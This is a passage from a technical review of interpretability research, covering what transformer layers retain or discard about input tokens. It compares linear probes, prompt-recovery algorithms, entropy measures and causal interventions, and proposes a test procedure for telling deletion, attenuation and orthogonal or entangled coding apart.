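Both methods use the state at each position to find the token there, which is easier than recovering the whole prompt from the last state alone. According to the theorem, the last state does identify the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering it to future work. The obvious method would be to try every prompt, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵ prompts of length ten.

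Distinct states may also be so close together that rounding merges them. A state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, the state can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. Specifying a prompt of 4,000 tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 68,000 bits, so there are more such prompts than states, and some prompts must share a state. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so this argument doesn't show that rounding merges any two natural texts.

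*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence of a tighter practical limit. It estimates the entropy of hidden states in a small Llama model after different numbers of tokens. In each layer, entropy rose as the text got longer and then levelled off, after more tokens in deeper layers. The paper suggests that each layer can hold only a limited amount of information about the text and discards or distorts the rest. The plateau could also come from a limit of the estimator.

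### Word identity across layers

Voita and colleagues tested how the training task affects what a model keeps. They trained six-layer transformers with the same architecture on the same text to predict the next word, fill in missing words or translate. To estimate mutual information, they sorted 5 million states of common tokens into 10,000 clusters and calculated how much the cluster revealed about the token.

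In the next-word model, information about the input token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token grew. In the translation model, information about the input token fell much less, as we would expect if the part of the model that produces the translation needs information about the original words. In the model that filled in missing words, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. This model has to output the word at the same position, so the word's identity becomes relevant again at the end.

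These differences are good evidence that the training task determines how prominent a word remains, but not that the word is deleted. A cluster estimate, like the binned estimates for tanh networks, can fall while every state is still distinct. Voita and colleagues also tested whether a state's nearest neighbours came from the same word. That test gave similar results and has the same limitation.

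Newer models show a similar decline. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models in six languages for a word's base form and its grammatical form, such as "walk" and the past tense for "walked". In English, a linear probe identified the base form with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy in early layers, but accuracy fell with depth. The drop was largest in Turkish, from 95 to 25 per cent. Grammatical form could be identified in every layer, usually with over 90 per cent accuracy.

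Li and Subramani recognise that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because there are far more base forms than grammatical forms, which makes the base form harder to identify. But in two models, accuracy for the base form also peaked early in training and then tended to decline, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the fall. The probes read the base form better from the residual stream than from the output of attention alone, which suggests that the stream carries the word past the attention layers.

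As a control, Li and Subramani gave each word form a random label and found that probes predicted these labels about as well as the true base forms. They take this as a sign that the probes relied on surface correlations and memorisation, but we would expect the same result if the layer identified the word, because a probe has to recognise a word form to recall its random label. They also describe word identity as becoming increasingly nonlinear, but a probe with 64 hidden units did only slightly better than a linear one.

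Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that the decline is uneven. In Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for comparing texts, a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the current token was highest in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. The recovery might have happened because attention brought the token's identity back from other positions, or because the middle layers had encoded it in a form the probe couldn't read.

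They also tested whether wording still affected the distances between sentences. Each test used a sentence, a paraphrase and a third sentence that shared many of the original's words but meant something different. A layer passed if the original and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the third sentence. Layers failed throughout the models, most often around the middle, where the probe also did worst.

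In the language models, wording affected the distances between representations even where individual words were hard for a probe to read. Mohan and colleagues found the reverse for orientation in vision transformers, where a probe could still read orientation after it had stopped affecting distances. A probe needs one set of weights that works for every word in every context, but shared wording can bring the representations of two sentences closer together however the model encodes the words.

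### Replacing the pieces of a word

The fall can be much sharper at the end of a word or name. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) examines words that a model splits into several tokens. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which is close in meaning to the whole word. The researchers trained linear probes to read the current token and its neighbours from each state in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

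On ordinary text, the probes gradually became less accurate with depth at identifying the current and previous tokens. At the last token of a word or name that spans several tokens, such as "Star Wars", their accuracy dropped abruptly in the early layers. The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens. When a name was a single token, the probe could still identify the token before it almost perfectly. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

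This is a plausible case of discarding information that is no longer relevant, but "erasure" overstates what the probes can show. A state that identifies the word "northeastern" also determines that the word's second piece is "ort". A general probe may fail to read "ort" because it can't map each word to its spelling, even though the spelling is recoverable from the state.

Feucht and colleagues also used this drop in probe accuracy to search text for sequences of tokens that a model treats as single words. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9 per cent of the sequences they found in Wikipedia articles were words or names made of several tokens, but in Llama-3-8b only about 5 per cent were. Some of the other sequences were common phrases. Both searches missed the great majority of multi-token words and names, so the drop is not a reliable sign that a model has merged tokens into a unit.

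### Compression in the middle layers

*Layer by Layer* (2025) compares how the intermediate layers of several kinds of language model compress or preserve information. According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, the paper shows that an entropy measure drops sharply in the middle layers and rises again later. The drop would be strong evidence that the model discards information if this entropy measured how much of the prompt remained.

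The measure describes how evenly a prompt's states spread over different directions. Put the states of all the tokens into a table X with one row per token, and let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the table's singular values. Then

H = −Σ pⱼ·log pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σσ²

Here pⱼ is the share of the states' total squared length that lies along the j-th direction. H is low when one direction dominates.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced most of the drop to a single token. In the middle layers of many models, the state of the marker at the start of the text becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer. They proved that one such state is enough to make H small. For example, if 100 tokens have perpendicular states of length one, H is 6.64 bits. If the first state then becomes 100 times longer, H falls to 0.14 bits, which looks like extreme compression even though the other 99 states haven't changed.

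The researchers confirmed the cause by removing the first feedforward layer's contribution to the marker's state in Llama-3-8B. Entropy then stayed at about 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The fall in entropy is therefore poor evidence for their proposal that middle layers preserve high-level context and discard redundant detail, though the proposal may be true.

Other results also show that this kind of compression and the loss of words can occur separately. Li and Subramani found that the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia have unusually large activations and concentrate their variance in very few directions, yet probe accuracy stayed high. Rizwan and colleagues found that information about word identity dipped around the middle layers even in a model whose entropy hardly changed with depth.

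Two studies disagree about whether middle layers represent meaning well. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that probes for sentence classification and similar tasks did best between 25 and 75 per cent of the way through the network. Rizwan and colleagues found that performance on several such tasks dipped between 40 and 60 per cent of the way through and peaked in the last few layers. The studies used different models, so the best layer may depend on the model as well as the task.

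### Tasks inferred from earlier tokens

For some sequences, we know exactly which facts about the earlier tokens matter. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences each generated by a hidden task. In the simplest case, the task was a biased die and the tokens were its rolls. The order of the earlier rolls is irrelevant, because only their frequencies help identify the die. In another case, the tokens were the steps of a Markov chain, where the current token and the hidden task together determine the probabilities for the next token.

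With three possible tasks and a long sequence, the task and the current token explained at least 92 per cent of the variance in a state at every layer reported for these two cases. Everything else about the earlier tokens explained the rest, which was only 0.4 to 0.5 per cent in the last layer. These measurements directly show that irrelevant wording was attenuated. But when the later tokens depended on a long series of brackets scattered through the sequence, the states encoded the entire series.

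The layers also differed in how they combined the task with the current token. In the early layers of the Markov-chain model, the effects of the two were nearly additive. In the last two layers, the task and token interacted, as in the layer (s, s·n), and this interaction accounted for 42 and 51 per cent of the variance they explained. This makes sense because the next token depends on the combination of the two. In the dice model, where the next roll doesn't depend on the current one, the interaction never exceeded 1.3 per cent.

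Yan and colleagues then tested whether a model handles familiar and new tasks in different subspaces. They trained models on three common tasks and many rare ones, and found the subspace spanned by the average states for the common tasks. They searched the directions perpendicular to it for a second subspace that mattered for the rare tasks. The table shows how much of the benefit of context disappeared when they intervened on each subspace in the middle layers. A value above 100 per cent means that predictions were worse than with no context.

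| Type of sequence | Common-task subspace: effect on familiar tasks | Common-task subspace: effect on new tasks | Second subspace: effect on familiar tasks | Second subspace: effect on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls of a die | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| Markov chain | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% |
| Linear regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% |

This is a clear double dissociation, and random subspaces of the same size had effects of only 1.9 to 3.0 per cent. The experiment found that one subspace, perpendicular to the other, contained nearly everything the models needed for new tasks. The search imposed the right angle by allowing only perpendicular directions. The intervention on the subspace needed for new tasks was stronger than an ordinary ablation, because it subtracted more than the activity present, reversing its sign.

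The separation disappeared in the last layers, where Yan and colleagues say a prediction signal shared by both kinds of task dominates. In 11 of 12 pretrained language models, states for unfamiliar word tasks were also nearly perpendicular to the subspace for familiar ones. But the researchers didn't intervene on these states to test whether the models use the two subspaces separately.

### Why a recoverable word can be unreadable

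In terms of usable information, a linear probe and SIPIT belong to different families of decoders, so they can give opposite results for the same state. The probe has to identify a word with one fixed set of weights, regardless of the rest of the text. SIPIT has the earlier words and can run the model to calculate the exact state that each candidate word would produce.

Suppose a word's identity, n, is +1 or −1 and shifts a state by 0.05n along one direction. The earlier words shift the state along the same direction by c, which varies across texts with a standard deviation of 1. If c is Gaussian, a probe that reads this direction identifies n correctly only 52 per cent of the time. SIPIT has already recovered the earlier words, so it can calculate c and check which of c + 0.05 and c − 0.05 matches the state.

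SIPIT would still succeed if noise or rounding moved the state by less than 0.05, which is half the distance between the two candidates. Nikolaou and colleagues prove this half-distance limit for the real algorithm. With larger errors, the nearest candidate may be wrong, and every later step then starts from the wrong text.

Re-encoding, as in the layer (s, s·n), can produce the same disagreement without any attenuation.

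Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails, the information isn't missing. That is right if the states are exact, but it doesn't show what the model can use. Like a probe, later layers read the stream with fixed weights and can't rerun the model on thousands of candidates. An outsider may therefore be able to fully recover a word that has almost no effect on the next prediction. Privacy depends on what the outsider can recover, so anyone who stores or transmits the states at every position should protect them like the original text, as both recovery studies recommend, even if a linear probe can read little from them.

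## Which tests, in which order, separate the explanations?

A linear probe can fail to decode a word that SIPIT, the prompt-recovery algorithm, recovers exactly from the same layer. Neither result alone shows how the layer encodes the word. Most other tests also fail to distinguish some of the explanations, but which ones varies by test, so running several usually separates them.

### A procedure for one layer

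The procedure requires a trained network, a copy with random weights and control over the test inputs.

1. Choose a relevant variable, s, and an irrelevant one, n. Make a set of inputs that contains every combination of their values equally often, and keep some inputs aside for testing. Decide on the layers and measures in advance and report all the results, as *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) recommends.
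2. Change only n and record how far the activations move, then do the same for s. If inputs that differ only in n always give identical activations, the layer has deleted n for those inputs. Otherwise, calculate the variance that each variable causes and compare it with the untrained copy.
3. Train decoders to read n, starting with a linear probe and moving on to larger and larger nonlinear networks. Repeat this with the untrained copy and with shuffled labels.
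4. Add random noise to the activations, in proportion to the layer's overall variation, and retrain the decoders at several noise levels.
5. Find the directions in which s and n shift the average activations, and measure how much they overlap. Compare the result with shuffled labels and with the untrained copy.
6. Remove, swap and gradually amplify n's contribution while the network runs, and check whether its answers change. As controls, remove random subspaces with the same dimension or the same variance.
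7. Retrain the network from the same initial weights on a task that needs both s and n, then repeat steps 2 to 6.

The order matters because the meaning of some results depends on earlier ones. For example, the angle in step 5 is meaningless if step 2 shows that n has no effect on the layer.

Shuffled labels matter more as the decoders in step 3 become more powerful. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), nonlinear probes seemed to succeed on a task about the colours of objects in six language models, but a control probe did at least as well in every model.

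The noise in step 4 helps measure the strength of n's signal. In the toy layer h = a·s·u + b·n·v, with u and v perpendicular, a linear probe's R² for n falls to one half when the standard deviation of the added noise equals b. The noise level that halves R² in this way therefore gives an estimate of b.

Step 5 uses average shifts because probe weights are a poor guide to direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions.

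After removing n in step 6, the researcher should train a new probe to check that n is gone. *Refit the Probe* gives the example of a layer (y, y), which stores the same variable twice. If the first probe reads only the first number, removing that direction leaves y intact in the second. In small networks that tracked parity or a sequence of permutations, removing one probe direction eliminated at most 4.9 per cent of accuracy. Removing many directions, one after another, eliminated 78 to 98 per cent of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 3.9 per cent. A researcher who had removed only one direction might have concluded that the networks hardly depended on the variable.

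Decoding accuracy may hardly change in step 7. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes for a linguistic property did about equally well whether or not the model's task required that property. Variance, overlap and the effect on the output are therefore more informative. The two networks should also be equally good at their tasks. In small networks, probes could read the type of the most recently opened bracket if the network was trained on bracket types, but not if it was trained on nesting depth. *Refit the Probe*, a follow-up at a larger scale, found that this difference disappeared once the networks had equal task accuracy.

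### What each explanation predicts

The table applies the tests to five versions of the toy layer. In the first four, a = 1, and b is 0 for deletion, 0.05 for attenuation and 1 for orthogonal and entangled coding. The attenuated and entangled signals lie 60° from u. The fifth layer is (s, s·n). The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the two signals. For an input with s = +1 and n = −1, the output is the projection onto u in the first four layers and the first number in the fifth. The values in the last column are expected rather than calculated.

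| Explanation | Variance from n | Linear R² | Nonlinear R² | Linear R² with noise | Overlap with s | Output change when n is removed | When n becomes relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (D) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | n appears in the layer |
| Attenuation (A) | 0.25% | 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.025 | n's signal grows |
| Orthogonal coding (O) | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | n starts to affect the output |
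| Entangled coding (E) | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Overlap shrinks, or later layers cancel it |
| Nonlinear re-encoding (N) | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | n becomes linearly readable |
| Explanations the test can't separate | O, E, N | D, N; also A, O, E | A, O, E, N | D, N; also O, E | A, E; also O, N | D, O, N | All, if measured only after retraining |

Without noise, a linear probe reads n perfectly under attenuation, orthogonal coding and entangled coding. Adding noise distinguishes attenuation from the other two, but separating orthogonal from entangled coding requires measuring the overlap or intervening.

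The variance from n, the noiseless linear R² and the overlap are together enough to identify every row in this idealised table. In a real network, the values will fall between the rows, and a variable can be both attenuated and orthogonal, so it is better to report the strength and the angle than to force the variable into one category.

### Calculating the effect on a fixed read-out

The angle between s and n doesn't by itself determine whether n causes errors. Suppose the next layer computes one output, y = w·h, with fixed weights w. Ignoring noise,

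y = a·s·(w·u) + b·n·(w·v)

n affects the output only through the second term, b·n·(w·v). This term is zero whenever w and v are perpendicular, however large b is. The table gives three examples with a = 1 and u = (1, 0).

| v | w | b | Contribution of s | Contribution of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 10 | ±1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.4 | ±0.28 | ±0.384 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) | 10 | ±0.6 | 0 |

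In the first row, n accounts for 99 per cent of the layer's variance and does no harm. In the second row, n accounts for only 14 per cent and its direction is perpendicular to that of s, but the output has the wrong sign whenever s and n have opposite signs. In the third row, the two signals overlap strongly, but the read-out cancels n, which also weakens the signal for s.

Orthogonal coding therefore keeps n from affecting the answer only if the read-out is perpendicular to v, as it is when it points along u. If the next layer has many outputs, v must be perpendicular to the weights of every one of them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls the functionally irrelevant part of a layer's activity its behavioural null-space.

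Researchers can test a read-out by keeping a decoder for one variable fixed, removing the other variable's subspace and measuring how much worse the decoder performs. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) did this for two quantities and compared the drop in performance with the principal angles between their subspaces. It excluded networks whose decoder was no better than always guessing the median, because a decoder that never worked can't show a meaningful drop. It also used random subspaces of the same dimension as a control.

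In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) used text edits to measure how much n shifts a probe's score relative to how much s does. In the toy layer, this ratio is b·(w·v) divided by a·(w·u), which is 0, 1.37 and 0 for the three rows.

### Ways to be misled

When two variables are correlated in the training data, a linear probe for one can also pick up the other. Klein trained linear probes on two language models to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service. In the training reviews, opinions of the service and the food agreed 90 per cent of the time. Nine probes on Qwen2.5-7B were statistically equivalent to the best one in accuracy. Changing only the opinion of the food shifted their scores by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service. When the training data were balanced, the shift for the near-best probes fell to between 2 and 28 per cent. Some of the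 remaining shift probably came from overlap between the service and food directions, which had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83.

Klein also made artificial data with almost the same formula as the toy layer. With balanced training, increasing the overlap raised the standard probes' sensitivity to n by 0.83 to 0.87, while their accuracy score changed by at most 0.03. One remedy is to choose the probe that does best on examples where the two variables disagree. For the restaurant reviews, this reduced the average shift from 69 to 54 per cent, or to 34 per cent when the candidate probes included some with the food direction removed.

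Averaging over positions can make task-irrelevant information seem deleted. Suppose a unit is +1 on the left half of an image and −1 on the right half when an object is on the left, and the signs flip when the object is on the right. The unit's average is zero in both cases, but its values at the separate positions show which side the object is on. Researchers should also probe all the positions together, without averaging. Klein repeated part of the study using only the last token of each text, and the main pattern held.

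With too few samples, a probe can put large weights on directions that have nothing to do with its target. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, calculate the typical size of such a weight in ordinary linear regression:

|weight| ≈ σ_f / (σ_v·√N)

Here σ_f is the standard deviation of the target, σ_v is the standard deviation of the activity along the direction, and N is the number of samples. With 8,000 samples and σ_f = 1, the weight is about 0.01 if σ_v is 1 but about 11 if σ_v is 0.001. The directions with the least variance can therefore dominate the probe. Penalizing large weights, as in ridge regression, reduces the problem.

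Estimated subspaces are also less reliable when samples are small. According to *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns* (2026), the possible error grows as the last direction kept and the first one dropped become closer in strength. If researchers used the labels to choose units or directions, they should repeat that choice every time they shuffle the labels. Otherwise the selection favors the real labels over the shuffled ones.

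The number of recordings can also exaggerate the amount of independent data, for example when ten recordings come from ten versions of one photograph. When *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) grouped its data by clusters of prompts, 195 and 120 samples became 75 and 24 clusters, and the uncertainty increased.

Another problem with brain recordings is that they include only some of the neurons. A formula in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) implies that a common way of estimating CKA, the similarity score, gives only about half the true value when two representations each have 100 effective dimensions and 100 recorded neurons.

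Variables that nobody thought to test are the hardest problem. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two independent features of a string of binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). The first two principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one, so a researcher who didn't know the task could easily have taken the hard feature for noise.

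Interventions don't solve this, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with methods such as regression or principal components. The 2025 article's most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step preserves the information the calculation needs, in a form designed to be unreadable. Neural networks are unlikely to go that far, but the example shows that information can be present even when decoders fail to find it.

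A partial safeguard is to run the network on natural inputs and calculate how much variance the named variables leave unexplained. Reconstructions and model metamers can then suggest what else the layer preserves or ignores. A small unexplained share isn't conclusive, because even 5 per cent of the variance would have been enough to contain the hard feature.

### Tests on networks with a known code

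Researchers can check a method on a network whose internal code they already know. *Tracr* (2023) compiles human-readable programs into a transformer's weights, so researchers know where each variable is and what it does.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) used Tracr to compile two programs for the same rule, which checks whether the previous token is "a" and the current one is "b". At four intermediate steps, Lžičař tested whether a pair of directions could explain the effect of removing the pair that the program used. On held-out sequences, the relative error was essentially zero for the correct pair and at least 0.67 for every incorrect pair taken from elsewhere in the program. The best of 500 random pairs had much lower errors, between 0.009 and 0.058. A search over many candidates can therefore find an incorrect pair that does almost as well as the correct one, so a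 fair control has to search just as widely.

The test could not pick out the correct pair at the final output, where all 500 random pairs did just as well. When Lžičař allowed the two directions within each pair to mix freely, the test could no longer pick out the correct pair at three of the four intermediate steps either.

*InterpBench* (2024) notes that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that none of the networks' features are in superposition. A measure of overlap would have little to detect in such a network. *InterpBench* instead provides transformers that implement a known circuit but have weights and activations similar to those of ordinary trained networks.

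Emneby and colleagues studied a four-layer transformer trained to predict the symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state. The researchers could calculate these probabilities, and the correct output for any set of them is known exactly. They compared three ways of finding the plane that represents the probabilities.

| Method | Decoding error | Output error after intervention | Variance along the directions found | Angle from the plane found by the search |
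|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Search for directions that change the output correctly | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

Ordinary regression decoded the probabilities about 40 times more accurately than ridge regression, but changing activations along the directions it found barely affected the network's output. Sampling error can't explain the difference in accuracy, because the data contained every sequence of up to eight symbols. The low-variance directions therefore carried information about the probabilities.

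Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the strength of the ridge penalty by how well interventions work. This is good advice for s but not for an orthogonally coded n, because changing n should not affect the output. For n, the average shift in step 5 is a sensible substitute, because the direction found by ridge regression approaches it as the penalty grows.

A good method should also find no separation when none is possible. Saha and colleagues tried to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category, which is impossible because the content determines the category. Their method found no double dissociation for this pair, although it did separate content from style.

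Simulations also support using more than one measure. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) generated responses from known models and compared regression with two methods based on the similarities between response patterns. None of the three consistently identified the correct model best. Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, offer more realistic artificial data. The data contain a hierarchy of known variables that linear probes can read from trained networks. They don't fix how a network encodes those variables, so they are better suited to testing decoders than to testing measures of angle.

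None of these studies built all five codes into otherwise similar networks and ran the full set of tests. Doing both would check the prediction table directly, with a second researcher trying to identify each network's code from the test results alone.
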